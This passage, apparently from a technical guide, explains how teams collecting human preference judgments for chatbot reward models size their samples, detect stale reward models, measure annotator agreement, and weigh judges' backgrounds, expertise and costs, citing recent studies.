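These numbers are minimums. If the true win rate is exactly 55 percent, about half of all samples of 384 will fall below 55 percent and fail the test. For an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, a team needs about 780 judgments, roughly twice as many. The judgments must also be independent. If ten people judge the same 40 conversations, their 400 choices contain less information than 400 choices about different conversations.

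Establishing a preference of 52 to 48 between two replies would take 2,401 people, too many to ask about a single pair. One judge's choice on such a pair is almost random. A reward model can still learn from near-ties if the replies in many pairs differ in the same way, for example if one is always slightly shorter, but it may need thousands of pairs to pick up a weak preference.

The same formula applies when a team compares two versions of its chatbot. If an early round produces a version that wins 70 percent of comparisons with its predecessor, 24 judgments could be enough to show the improvement. If a later version wins only 52 percent, showing it takes a hundred times as many judgments, so checking each round becomes more expensive as the improvements get smaller.

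Teams have treated near-ties differently. Anthropic dropped them, which lowers the share of items kept in the budget formula. If half the pairs in a late round are near-ties, dropping them doubles the price of each usable pair. Meta kept them but trained its reward model to put larger score gaps between replies that judges had rated as clearly different. This raised overall accuracy on the helpfulness test only slightly, from 62.5 to about 63 percent. Meta also varied how randomly its models wrote, which made the two replies more likely to differ.

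Leaving some near-ties unresolved does little harm, because a user loses little by getting the slightly worse of two good replies. Touvron and colleagues argue that accuracy on clearly different replies matters most for improving the chatbot. But a team that drops near-ties should still count them, because the proportion of near-ties helps it judge whether another round is worthwhile.

### Deciding when a new round is due

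A reward model is stale when it no longer predicts people's choices between the current chatbot's replies. The simplest test is to collect a few hundred new comparisons and count how many the reward model predicts correctly. In the running example, 400 single judgments cost about $1,670, or 1 percent of the price of a round.

The average accuracy can mislead, however. A reward model with the accuracies of Meta's helpfulness model gets 66 percent right overall if the four ratings are equally common. If the shares change to 10, 20, 30 and 40 percent, from the clearest preferences to near-ties, the average falls to under 62 percent even though accuracy on each rating is unchanged. The team should therefore compare accuracy on pairs with the same rating. A fall from 80 to 65 percent on clearly different replies, measured on at least 100 such pairs, is good evidence that the reward model is stale.

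If the reward model stays accurate on clearly different replies while near-ties become more common, the chatbot has become good at the prompts people are giving it, and the reward model is not out of date. Another round of collection with the same prompts would mostly produce more near-ties. Harder prompts, or judges who can spot smaller faults, are a better use of the money.

The reward model's scores also predict how often a new version will win. A lead of 1.0 point, for example, predicts a win 73 percent of the time. If judges prefer the new version only 60 percent of the time, the scores have risen faster than the quality of the replies. By the formula above, about 57 judgments are enough to tell those two rates apart. Bai and colleagues' chatbots improved significantly during training, but crowdworkers' preferences did not match the reward model's predictions, and changes in the replies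 accounted for a significant part of the mismatch.

Another check needs no new judgments. Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half and used only one of the models to train the chatbot. The two models' scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples, after which the model used in training gave higher scores. A team can stop training at that point and collect new comparisons. But both halves came from the same judges and chatbots, so the check won't reveal errors that both reward models share.

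Meta did something similar with a second reward model trained on public comparisons. It saw no divergence and suspected that its regular updates had prevented it. In the next batch, it also had judges compare replies from the new and previous versions of the chatbot, which tested the new version at no extra cost.

These checks detect staleness only after it has begun, and booking new judges can take weeks. A team is therefore safer collecting feedback on a regular schedule, as Anthropic and Meta did, and using the checks to decide when to retrain, how large the next batch should be and which prompts it should contain.

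### Fresh replies and old judgments

Research from 2025 and 2026 still finds an advantage in training on the chatbot's own replies. *CroCo* (2026) applied DPO to EuroLLM-9B, a multilingual model, using replies written by another model, aya-3B. This improved on the starting model by at most 1.7 points, and often not at all. When trained on its own replies, EuroLLM-9B improved in 10 of 14 settings. Judging by its name, aya-3B is a third the size of EuroLLM-9B, so weaker replies might explain part of the gap. *CroCo* rejects this explanation because the researchers saw the same effect whichever model supplied the replies. The experiment did not test who should judge the replies.

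Other researchers try to get more out of old judgments. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, retrain the reward model as the chatbot trains, giving more weight to old comparisons whose replies the current chatbot is more likely to write. This made the reward model more accurate and improved the final chatbot without any new judgments. But weighting can only emphasise replies already in the data, so it can't teach the reward model to mark down needless caveats if no old reply contains one.

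A reward model can also learn from the current chatbot's replies without new human judgments, as in *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026). One of the simpler methods tested there trains the reward model to prefer the highest-scoring reply in a group to the lowest-scoring one. The labels come from the reward model's own scores, so if it overrates needless caveats, this method alone would reinforce the mistake.

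For human judgments, the clearest evidence is still Anthropic's controlled test, which dates from 2022 and used models much weaker than today's. Aouad and colleagues left both human preferences and repeated collection to future work. Companies that still buy comparisons every few weeks could settle the question by repeating Anthropic's test with a current chatbot, the same number of judgments in each run and the same judges throughout.

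## Keeping judges consistent

A team can compare rounds of feedback only if its judges apply the same standard in each. Teams usually check this by giving two people the same pairs of replies and measuring the agreement rate, the share of pairs for which both choose the same reply.

Two people tossing coins would agree half the time. Cohen's kappa measures how much better than chance the judges do:

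kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the rate two judges would reach if each kept their usual mix of answers but chose without reading. If both pick the left-hand reply half the time, it is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 50 percent. An agreement rate of 73 percent then gives a kappa of 0.23 / 0.5 = 0.46. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement at the chance rate gives 0. (Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha do the same job for larger groups.)

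Kappa can be very low even when judges usually agree, if one answer is much more common than the other. In *PrivacyAlign* (2026), a dataset about how AI agents handle private information, judges agreed 75.8 percent of the time on whether a reply omitted something. They saw this fault in only 16.5 percent of replies, so two people ticking the box at random that often would agree about 72 percent of the time. Kappa was therefore only 0.12. In a check reported in *PairPref* (2026), one person accepted all 200 items and another accepted 199, so they agreed 99.5 percent of the time but had a kappa of 0. Neither number shows whether the two would recognise a bad item, because there were hardly any to find. For rare faults, such as dangerous medical advice, a team learns more from the cases that at least one judge flagged.

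The treatment of ties matters just as much. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), people comparing research ideas gave the same answer 44 percent of the time. They chose opposite ideas in 10 percent of cases, and in the other 46 percent one person chose an idea while the other called a tie. Nakano and colleagues counted such cases as half an agreement, which would raise the 44 percent to 67. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) left out every comparison in which either person was indifferent, which could raise it to as much as 81 percent.

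### Who agrees with whom

Stiennon and colleagues trained OpenAI models to summarise Reddit posts. Later projects used the study's agreement rates as a reference point, but published rates often compare different kinds of people.

| Who was compared | Agreement | Kappa if choices are balanced |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: judges with each other | 72% | 0.44 |
| Summaries: researchers with each other | 73% | 0.46 |
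| Summaries: judges with researchers | 73–77% | 0.46–0.54 |
| WebGPT: judges with each other | 73% | 0.46 |
| WebGPT: judges with researchers | 74% | 0.48 |
| InstructGPT: contractors who produced training data | 72.6% | 0.45 |
| InstructGPT: contractors who did not | 77.3% | 0.55 |
| Anthropic: crowdworkers with researchers | about 63% | 0.26 |

The agreement rate depends on the pairs as well as the judges. In the summarisation project, agreement with the researchers ranged from about 65 percent for the least proficient judges on the hardest pairs to about 85 percent for the best judges on the easiest. This makes the InstructGPT result hard to interpret. OpenAI had screened one group partly for agreement with its researchers, yet the unscreened group agreed more with one another, possibly because they had easier pairs.

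Anthropic chose its crowdworkers for the quality of their writing, did not test their agreement, and largely let them decide what "helpful" meant. De Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, gave 1,000 of Anthropic's pairs to new annotators, whose choices matched the original ones 59 percent of the time.

Newer datasets show a similar spread. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) had three experts judge each of 5,651 pairs of research reports, and the experts agreed 71.4 percent of the time. Kappa was 0.50 for law and regulation but 0.35 for the arts. On conversations that tested emotional intelligence, the three raters in *AttuneBench* (2026) agreed 57.6 percent of the time on average, and one pair of raters agreed slightly less often than chance would predict.

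The much higher kappa of 0.89 in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a set of 40,476 comparisons, is a weighted kappa. Judges marked how strongly they preferred a reply, and the weighting penalises each disagreement by the square of its size, so neighbouring answers count as almost the same. Given how widely the answers were spread, two judges could differ by one step on about four fifths of the pairs and still have a weighted kappa of 0.89.

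A team can also raise agreement by discarding the ratings that disagree most. *HelpSteer2* (2024) collected up to five ratings per reply and kept the three that agreed most. Together with other improvements, this raised the weighted kappa for helpfulness from 0.465 to 0.706. Some of that gain is automatic, because this selection would raise agreement even among random ratings. If five people chose between A and B by tossing coins, at least three would always match, and keeping those three would give perfect agreement.

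### Majority voting

If disagreement comes from mistakes, asking more people should cancel some of them out. Suppose that every pair has one right answer and that each judge finds it with probability p, independently of the others. Two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

An agreement rate of 72 percent corresponds to p = 0.83. A majority of three is right if all three judges are right or exactly two are:

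p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 0.92

A researcher who is also right 83 percent of the time would agree with that majority in 0.92 × 0.83 + 0.08 × 0.17 = 78 percent of cases. Stiennon and colleagues found that taking the most common choice of three judges raised agreement with the researchers from 72 to 77 percent, close to the calculated figure.

The close fit does not prove that the judges made mistakes. The formulas and their predictions would be the same if nobody erred and, on every pair, 83 percent of people truly preferred one reply and 17 percent the other. The result does count against the possibility that people are unanimous on 44 percent of pairs and evenly split on the rest. In that case, two judges would still agree 72 percent of the time, but a majority vote would not raise agreement with the researchers.

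By the same reasoning, a reward model that always predicted the report most experts prefer could match a single expert up to 83 percent of the time, because only the expert's choice would vary. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics* treats the experts' 71.4 percent agreement as a practical upper bound for any model trained on their labels. That bound is too low unless the experts are either unanimous or evenly split on every pair of reports.

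If the simple model holds, a team with 30,000 judgments can have 30,000 labels that are 83 percent right or 10,000 that are 92 percent right. Stiennon and colleagues usually collected one label per pair to cover more pairs. They also found that removing judges with low agreement did not improve the reward model, and that keeping low-confidence labels was better than dropping them. Extra votes are easier to justify for an audit set, which the team keeps out of training and uses to check its models, because an error there distorts every later check.

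### Scales, experience and instructions

Consistency also depends on how a team asks judges to rate replies. In *Towards Best Experiment Design for Evaluating Dialogue System Output*, Santhanam and Shaikh (2019) had four groups of 40 crowdworkers judge chatbot replies to 50 conversations. The first group scored replies from 1 to 6. The second gave each reply a number relative to a human-written reply fixed at 100. The third did the same, except that a formula set the human-written reply's number. The fourth ranked the replies from best to worst.

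The table gives intraclass correlations, where 1 means perfectly reliable ratings. The consistency version ignores whether some raters give higher scores than others throughout, while the agreement version counts this as disagreement.

| Design | Readability: consistency | Readability: agreement | Coherence: consistency | Coherence: agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
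| Relative to 100 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Relative to a calculated number | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Best-to-worst ranking | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

On the 6-point scale, raters ordered the replies similarly but used different parts of the scale. Giving them a shared reference point of 100 mostly removed this difference. But the correlation between readability and coherence scores was then 0.79, compared with 0.10 on the 6-point scale. Raters anchored to 100 may have given similar numbers for both questions, which would make them more consistent but not more accurate.

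Raters with no experience of judging chatbots appeared more reliable than experienced ones in all four designs. However, the newcomers were the larger group, and an average over more people is steadier. In the ranking design, reliability for readability was 0.70 among 27 newcomers and 0.54 among 13 experienced raters. If these figures describe group averages, as their pattern suggests, adjusting for group size removes this gap and narrows the readability gaps in the other designs. Faster raters also seemed more reliable in three of the four designs, but they were again the larger group. These results are therefore a weak reason to prefer beginners or to ask raters to work faster.

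*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) found that people making aesthetic judgments agreed more with the group when they compared pairs than when they rated single items from 1 to 5. Correlations between each judge's ranking and the group's ranged from 0.78 to 0.92 for comparisons and from 0.71 to 0.87 for ratings. One rater gave a 1 or a 5 10 percent of the time, while another did so 81 percent of the time.

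Small changes to the instructions can also affect agreement. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) cites earlier work in which paraphrasing the guidelines lowered kappa from 0.81 to 0.72, although the judges confirmed that both versions described the same task. For balanced two-way choices, this means agreement fell from about 90 to 86 percent. A team that rewrites its instructions between rounds should have judges redo some old pairs under the new wording before attributing a change in the results to the chatbot.

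### Training and monitoring judges

Stiennon and colleagues did many comparisons themselves and discussed their disagreements with a few hired judges before drafting the instructions. New judges worked through a shared set of examples, and for some of these they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. During the main collection, judges wrote down their interpretation of each summary before seeing the original post, which exposed ambiguities they would have missed if they had read the post first.

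About 10 to 20 percent of each judge's questions came from a shared pool, so the researchers could measure agreement while most pairs had only one judge. They showed judges their disagreements, answered questions in a chat room and held occasional video calls. The researchers themselves agreed 65 to 80 percent of the time when working alone and about 95 percent after discussing a comparison. Some of that gain probably came from noticing errors, but people can also talk each other into the same mistake.

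Even trained judges may not read everything. De Langis and colleagues recorded what 300 participants read by blurring each conversation and having them uncover the text with the mouse. People skipped more words toward the end of a reply, especially in the reply they rejected. Each participant judged only ten pairs, so long hours can't explain this. If the sentence about the landlord's 14-day deadline comes last, some judges will choose without reading it. As replies grow longer over successive rounds, more of the text is at risk of being skipped.

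People who agreed with each other reread more, while those who disagreed went back and forth between the two replies more and read more slowly, at 338 milliseconds per word compared with 315. The share of words people read was not clearly related to agreement. Hesitation may therefore be a sign that the replies are hard to compare, and a team that dismisses slow judges could lose its careful ones. These findings are correlations, though, and people uncovered the text with a mouse, which is slower than ordinary reading.

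Fatigue could make skipping worse. The surveys of WebGPT's contractors did not measure whether their judgments deteriorated as they tired, but a team could check this by putting shared items at the start and end of a shift and comparing agreement rates.

Judges may also change their standards over weeks, which Stiennon and colleagues call labeler drift. To detect it, they had judges compare an early model's summaries with Reddit users' summaries in most batches, and tracked how often judges preferred each source. The preference stayed roughly constant. With 400 such comparisons per batch, however, two batches can differ by up to 7 points by chance alone, so they would not notice a smaller drift.

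### Judges who use AI

A judge who secretly asks a chatbot for the answer may pass all these checks. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) repeated 14 studies in which people had labelled texts. On the seven tasks where people agreed most, their average alpha was 0.61, and every AI model except the oldest had an alpha with them of between 0.47 and 0.64. On the other seven, people's average alpha was 0.28, and the models' alpha with them was between 0.29 and 0.44. The study tested whether AI could replace human labellers rather than how to catch cheats, but its results suggest that checking for low agreement won't expose judges who use a chatbot.

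The judge might even look unusually good. In *Distill, Debate, Discover*, two AI models gave exactly the same answer as people about 64 percent of the time, and the same answer as each other 82 percent of the time. People matched each other only 44 percent of the time, though the human sample was small and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 30 to 58 percent. If several contractors consult chatbots, the team may see its agreement rate rise and conclude that the training has worked.

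A sudden rise in agreement among judges who have no contact is worth investigating, as are choices made faster than anyone could read the replies. A reading record like the one de Langis and colleagues collected could show that a judge never uncovered the text, although someone determined to cheat could still move the mouse over it without reading it.

### Agreement without validity

Judges can agree because they have learned the same arbitrary rules. In *Common Law Annotations*, Lee, DeLucia and colleagues (2023) compare such rules to the precedents that courts in different countries develop separately. They had six pairs of researchers rate the same chatbot replies from 1 to 5 for appropriateness, information content and humanlikeness. They deliberately kept the definitions brief, and each pair wrote its own guidelines.

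Two pairs of judges rated the same 50 items repeatedly, discussing their differences each time, until their average kappa passed 0.7. The other four pairs received new items after each discussion and never reached that level. But agreement between the two successful pairs was much lower than agreement within each pair, especially on information content. One pair had decided it meant how specific a reply was, while the other counted sentences and checked whether the facts were correct. When rating humanlikeness, two of the remaining pairs ignored the conversation, so a reply that merely repeated the user's words could score well, while two others gave such replies low scores.

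Lee and colleagues then gave the six sets of guidelines to crowdworkers who had reached a kappa above 0.7 with the researchers in a trial.

| Average kappa among crowdworkers | Appropriateness | Information content | Humanlikeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same guidelines, pairs 1 and 2 | 0.48 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Different guidelines, pairs 1 and 2 | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| Same guidelines, pairs 3 to 6 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
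| Different guidelines, pairs 3 to 6 | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

Agreement was low even among people following the same document, so the documents did not fully capture the researchers' shared understanding. Judgments of appropriateness were the most consistent across guidelines, probably because every pair had taken it to mean that a reply made sense in context. All the researchers were co-authors of the study, and the chatbots were older, but the problem applies to any team that asks which reply is more "helpful". If a team moves to a new vendor, the new judges may agree with each other just as often but reward different replies.

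A high agreement rate shows that judges share a rule, but the team still has to check whether it is the rule the team intended. One way is to have a second group write guidelines from the same short definition, then see where judgments made under the two sets of guidelines differ. Some differences will come from unclear wording, and others from people who understand the question but want different things.

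### Answers without a preference

Researchers who rely on agreement rates, votes or guidelines assume that judges have a preference to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that this is often false, especially for questions about values. They draw on survey research, which shows that people commonly answer questions they have no opinion about. In a 1964 study, the political scientist Philip Converse found that some people's answers to the same political questions varied almost randomly from one time to the next. Other people form a preference only when asked, so their answer depends on what the wording or order brings to mind.

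Ghafouri and colleagues looked for such answers in PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot replies. They found 44 cases in which one person had given an identical exchange scores at least 15 points apart. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers classed 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, meaning that the content gave no plausible basis for a preference. They attributed another 14 to preferences formed on the spot, such as scores of 87 and 54 for a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model. Four seemed to come from misreading the task, and one seemed to reflect a real but unsettled view.

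The researchers selected these cases for being inconsistent, so they show that the problem exists but not how common it is. The cases also involve scores for single replies. A person may not know what score a greeting deserves and still reliably prefer it to a rude one. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one reply is clearly better.

Their other dataset, PluriHarms, contains ratings of how harmful requests are. One person rated a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 and a reworded version 0. Less consistent raters also scored requests about 13 points less harmful on average, and removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6 percent of requests. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that the inconsistency is more than random noise, which would cancel out in a large sample. But someone who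 rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so the scale might produce part of this pattern. If so, filtering by consistency would mainly remove lenient raters. Whether removing inconsistent raters would improve a reward model is untested.

Ghafouri and colleagues say the inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks, which is evidence against the simpler explanation that the judges weren't paying attention. An error rate describes how often a judge's choice differs from their real preference, so adding each judge's error rate to the reward model's formula doesn't account for judges who have no real preference.

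Asking the same person again can help separate these explanations. If random errors are the only reason two judges agree just 72 percent of the time, each should also match their own earlier answers about 72 percent of the time. If the reason is settled tastes, each should match their own answers nearly always. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten people repeat comparisons of chatbot replies after three days. They chose the same side in 68 percent of 75 cases, but in only 17 of the 29 where their first preference had been slight. People therefore matched their own answers no better than different people matched each other in most of the projects above, which suggests unstable answers more than firm differences in taste. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the study had only ten participants and used a different task.

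A good repeat test leaves enough time for people to forget their answers and swaps the order of the replies, so that a habit of picking the left-hand one shows up as inconsistency. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) used this design for ratings of how similar two texts were, and added pairs of identical texts to catch inattention. Judges were attentive enough to give identical pairs the top score in 46 of 48 ratings, but they repeated their exact rating of ordinary pairs in only 16 to 19 of 24 cases, depending on the question.

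In the running example, repeating 2 percent of a round's 37,500 judgments would cost $3,125. If people often reverse their choices on some kinds of prompt, the team can offer a "no preference" option there or stop buying those comparisons. Collecting more votes on them would help only if people lean one way on average. If people stick to their choices but disagree with each other, they may have different values or be reading the question differently. Repeating judgments won't reveal that a judge always takes "helpful" to mean "informative", so the team has to ask its judges what they thought the word meant.

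## Choosing judges who differ

When judges want different things from a chatbot, the reward model mostly learns what the busiest judges want, and there may be very few of them. When Anthropic first assessed its crowdworkers, roughly 20 people had produced about 80 percent of its data. Five contractors produced half of WebGPT's data.

A team can measure this concentration as an effective number of judges, meaning the number of equally active people who would produce the same concentration:

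effective number = 1 / (sum of the squares of each judge's share)

If each of WebGPT's five busiest contractors supplied 10 percent of the comparisons and each of the other 51 supplied about 1 percent, the squares of those shares add up to 0.055 and the effective number is 18. It would be lower if the shares within either group were less even. For Anthropic's early data, the effective number was at most about 31, however many other people took part.

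Bai and colleagues assessed the writing of only these prolific workers and kept the ones they liked for the rest of the project. The same workers wrote the messages to the chatbot, so a few people also chose much of the subject matter. Workers on Mechanical Turk supplied about four fifths of the final datasets because they produced data much faster than the contractors on Upwork.

Capping each person's share of the judgments limits the problem. In the running example, if no judge may supply more than 5 percent of a round (1,875 of 37,500 judgments), the effective number of judges can't fall below 20. The cap may slow the round down, because the fastest judges have to stop early.

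### What developers reveal about their judges

Outsiders know more about Anthropic's early project than about most others. In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) examined what the public documents for six families of models (GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, Gemma and Qwen) revealed about how developers collected human feedback. The fullest descriptions of judges date from 2022. OpenAI reported that 53 percent of InstructGPT's contractors were in Southeast Asia and 17 percent in the United States, that three quarters were under 35, and that about 90 percent had a university education. Anthropic's crowdworkers all lived in the United States, and 68 percent were White.

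Later documents contain much less about hiring and screening. Chalkidis found nothing on either in OpenAI's reports on GPT-4 and its successors, or in any of the documents for Gemma and Qwen. Meta described a screening test for Llama 2 in 2023, but it was for people who wrote demonstrations, and Meta didn't give their number or backgrounds. For Claude 3 and Claude 4, Anthropic said that it worked with several data platforms and listed the kinds of task. Google said it considered gender, age and ethnicity for "certain" data work on Gemini, but it is unclear whether that work included comparisons.

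In *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, Xu and colleagues cite this survey for the claim that developers of major models virtually stopped describing their judges after 2022. Llama 2 is a partial exception, but the claim is broadly right. Chalkidis suggests that developers now write more about new capabilities, may have little new to report about human feedback, and rely more on data written by models. He does not rule out commercial secrecy. Without these descriptions, people outside the companies can't check whether today's judges are a narrow group.

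### Judges' backgrounds and their ratings

The choice of judges matters only if different people would give different judgments. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers, who described themselves and the behaviour they wanted from a chatbot, then talked to several models and scored the replies. The 8,011 conversations include controversial topics by design. According to *PRISM-X* (2026), a later study that uses the data, the participants came from 75 countries, and samples of 300 people in the United Kingdom and the United States matched each country's census for age, gender and ethnicity.

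Even this sample becomes small when a team divides it into groups. With 300 people, a group that makes up a tenth of the population has 30 members, so an estimate of the share who prefer one reply has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. The other 900 participants average about a dozen per country. PRISM also has only one participant per conversation, so if older people score replies lower, they may have stricter standards or may have asked about different things.

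Comparing groups fairly requires people from each to judge the same replies. An early attempt was the DICES dataset (2023), which contains safety ratings of chatbot conversations by a deliberately varied group of people. According to *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), its main result was that raters disagreed substantially about safety and that demographic factors systematically predicted the disagreement.

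In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate replies from a shared set of 1,761 prompts and replies on gender-related subjects. The replies came from a model without safety training, so many were likely to be objectionable. Each person rated five replies from 1 to 5 on five qualities, including toxicity and helpfulness. The researchers then used a regression to estimate how much each characteristic of the rater mattered when the others stayed the same.

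The large percentage differences reported are probably changes in the odds of a higher rating, because they come from ordinal regression, which normally gives changes in odds. A group is also unlikely to give ratings 58 percent higher on a 5-point scale. Based on this interpretation, the last column of the table shows what share of each group would rate a reply above some level if 50 percent of the comparison group did.

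| Raters | Compared with | Quality | Reported difference | Share, against 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | Women | Toxicity | −18% | 45% |
| Men | Women | Stereotypical bias | −20.9% | 44% |
| Conservatives | Liberals | Emotional awareness | +27% | 56% |
| Conservatives | Liberals | Sensitivity | +27.9% | 56% |
| Black raters | White raters | Emotional awareness | +44% | 59% |
| Black raters | White raters | Sensitivity | +58% | 61% |
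| Aged 51–60 | Aged 18–30 | Helpfulness | −40.6% | 37% |

The researchers list 20 combinations of quality and characteristic (gender, age, politics and ethnicity), and only these seven show clear effects. Political views, for example, had no clear effect on ratings of toxicity. People in the same group also disagreed a good deal. For toxicity, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.38 among women, 0.38 among men, and between 0.33 and 0.44 in the political and ethnic groups. Knowing that a judge is a woman is therefore little help in predicting how she will rate a particular reply.

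To see whether such differences affect the chatbot, Ali and colleagues trained separate versions of seven models on each group's ratings, using equal numbers from each group. Versions trained on women's ratings scored 3.5 points lower for toxicity, on a 100-point scale, than versions trained on men's. Training on liberals' ratings instead of conservatives' raised emotional awareness by 4.9 points, and training on White raters' instead of Black raters' raised it by 4.6. Who did the rating mattered much less than whether the model had this training at all, since training on everyone's toxicity ratings lowered toxicity by about 24 points.

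GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, gave these scores, which matched human experts' verdicts 85 percent of the time. Black and conservative raters had found the original replies more emotionally aware, so their ratings probably gave the models fewer examples of what to avoid. The models trained on those ratings fell short of GPT-4o-mini's standard, which may not be the standard of Black or conservative users. Asking members of each group to compare the two versions would better test which one serves them.

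Judges' backgrounds don't always affect their choices. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), people chose between two courses of action, one of which showed more of a psychological trait than the other. Across about 23,000 judgments, people favoured the trait at similar rates whatever their nationality, age or gender. However, most participants lived in the United States or the United Kingdom, so the result is weak evidence about wider cultural differences.

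### Crowdworkers and experts

Teams can also recruit judges for their expertise, though the budget showed how expensive that is. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) examined MultiPref, a dataset in which two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each of 10,461 pairs of replies from six models. The experts disagreed with each other on half of the pairs, so the "expert opinion" often depends on a rule for breaking ties. Jha avoided this problem by concentrating on the 2,885 pairs where the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and the two experts did too. Crowdworkers and experts chose opposite winners on 9.2 percent of these pairs, and on another 14.4 percent one group chose a winner while the other called a tie.

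These reversals do not prove that experts have different standards. Suppose that all four judges came from the same population and each found the better reply 83 percent of the time, the figure that fitted OpenAI's summaries if all disagreement was random error. Two judges would both be right 69 percent of the time and both be wrong 3 percent of the time. Among pairs of replies where each side was unanimous, the two sides would then contradict each other in

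2 × 0.69 × 0.03 / (0.69 + 0.03)² = 8 percent

of cases. This calculation ignores ties, but it suggests that much of the 9.2 percent could come from having only two judges on each side. Comparing crowdworkers with other crowdworkers on the same pairs would show how much is left for expertise to explain.

Jha also found that crowdworkers and experts ranked the six models in the same order. Rankings can match even when individual judgments differ, because a ranking depends on averages. If crowdworkers prefer a model in 60 of 100 comparisons, and experts reverse five of its wins and four of its losses, it still wins 59. In MultiPref, changing the judges moved each model's win rate by less than 3 percentage points.

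A shift of that size is more likely to change the ranking when the models are close together. The difference between two models' shifts had a standard deviation of 2.6 points. If six models are evenly spaced over the range that Jha observed, neighbours are 4.0 points apart. Each neighbouring pair then has about a 6 percent chance of swapping, and the chance that at least one of the five pairs swaps is 28 percent. With ten models evenly spaced over the same range, neighbours are 2.2 points apart, each pair has about a 20 percent chance of swapping, and the chance that at least one of the nine pairs swaps is 86 percent.

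The 86 percent is a rough extrapolation. The real gaps between the six models in MultiPref ranged from 0.8 to 11.1 points, and Jha estimates that the closest pair had a 38 percent chance of swapping. The whole ranking must be at least as likely to change as that one pair, so the formula's 28 percent is too low for these models. A resampling test also gave 28 percent, which Jha finds reassuring, but the test used the real gaps and the formula used equal ones, so the match may be a coincidence. The general point still holds, because small shifts are more likely to change the ranking when models are close together.

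Jha expects the reversed labels to matter more for reward models, which learn from individual comparisons, but did not test this. Random reversals would largely cancel out in training, as they do in a ranking, but a consistent difference between the groups would not. If experts regularly preferred replies with the caveat that the law varies from place to place, and crowdworkers preferred a definite answer, the two groups' labels would produce different chatbots, even if the groups agreed on which company's model was best.

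### When experts disagree

Experts can disagree too, so hiring them doesn't remove the need to choose whose views count. Jafari and colleagues had three psychiatrists rate 360 replies about mental health from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2. The psychiatrists practised together for 90 minutes, then rated each reply from 1 to 5 for eight qualities, including empathy and the severity of possible harm. Their reliability was poor on all eight, with intraclass correlations from 0.09 to 0.30, below a common minimum of 0.40. They differed most over replies that might reinforce hallucinations or support suicidal thoughts, and least over replies about ADHD.

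In interviews after the ratings, each psychiatrist described a different idea of a good reply. Expert A looked first for anything that could hurt someone and gave the highest ratings. Expert B cared more about whether the user would go on to seek help, and thought a safe but cold reply could drive them away. Expert B also said that there is no objective test for a good reply. Expert C gave the lowest ratings and paid most attention to what the chatbot couldn't know about a user's culture and circumstances.

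The experts disagreed most about how well replies stated the chatbot's limits. For a high score, Expert C required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional, and so gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2. Expert A was satisfied if a reply did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Jafari and colleagues call this an irreducible conflict of values. The values do conflict, but a developer can still decide what its own chatbot should do. If it requires the reminder in every reply about self-harm, Expert A can check for it while thinking the rule unnecessary.

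The study probably overstates how much the three would disagree in comparisons. A psychiatrist who rates everything a point lower than a colleague may still pick the same reply from a pair, but this measure of reliability counts the difference in strictness as disagreement. Each psychiatrist also rated every reply only once, so the researchers could not measure how consistently each one rated the same reply. But the interviews give reasons for disagreement that more practice would not remove. A psychiatrist who puts safety first may prefer a different reply than one who puts continued contact first.

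In the running example, asking three psychiatrists to judge one pair costs $175. If the three have different ideas of good care, adding a fourth or fifth won't reveal the correct answer. Jafari and colleagues suggest asking experts to state their approach before they start. A team can then see whether everyone on its panel is like Expert A, and a crisis helpline can recruit people whose approach suits its callers.

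### The cost of covering groups

Recruiting a varied panel is much cheaper than measuring what each group in it prefers. Estimating to within 5 points what share of a whole population prefers reply A takes 384 judgments, according to the sample-size formula used for near-ties. Ten groups need 384 each, because a group's size barely affects the sample it requires unless the group is tiny. At $4.17 per judgment, a single question costs the following amounts:

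| What the team estimates to within 5 points | Judgments | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| The whole population's preference | 384 | $1,600 |
| Each of ten groups' preferences | 3,840 | $16,000 |
| The difference between any two of ten groups | 7,680 | $32,000 |
| Each of thirty groups' preferences | 11,520 | $48,000 |

Measuring the difference between two groups takes twice as many judgments because both estimates contain error. Two genders, five age bands and three political leanings already make thirty groups.

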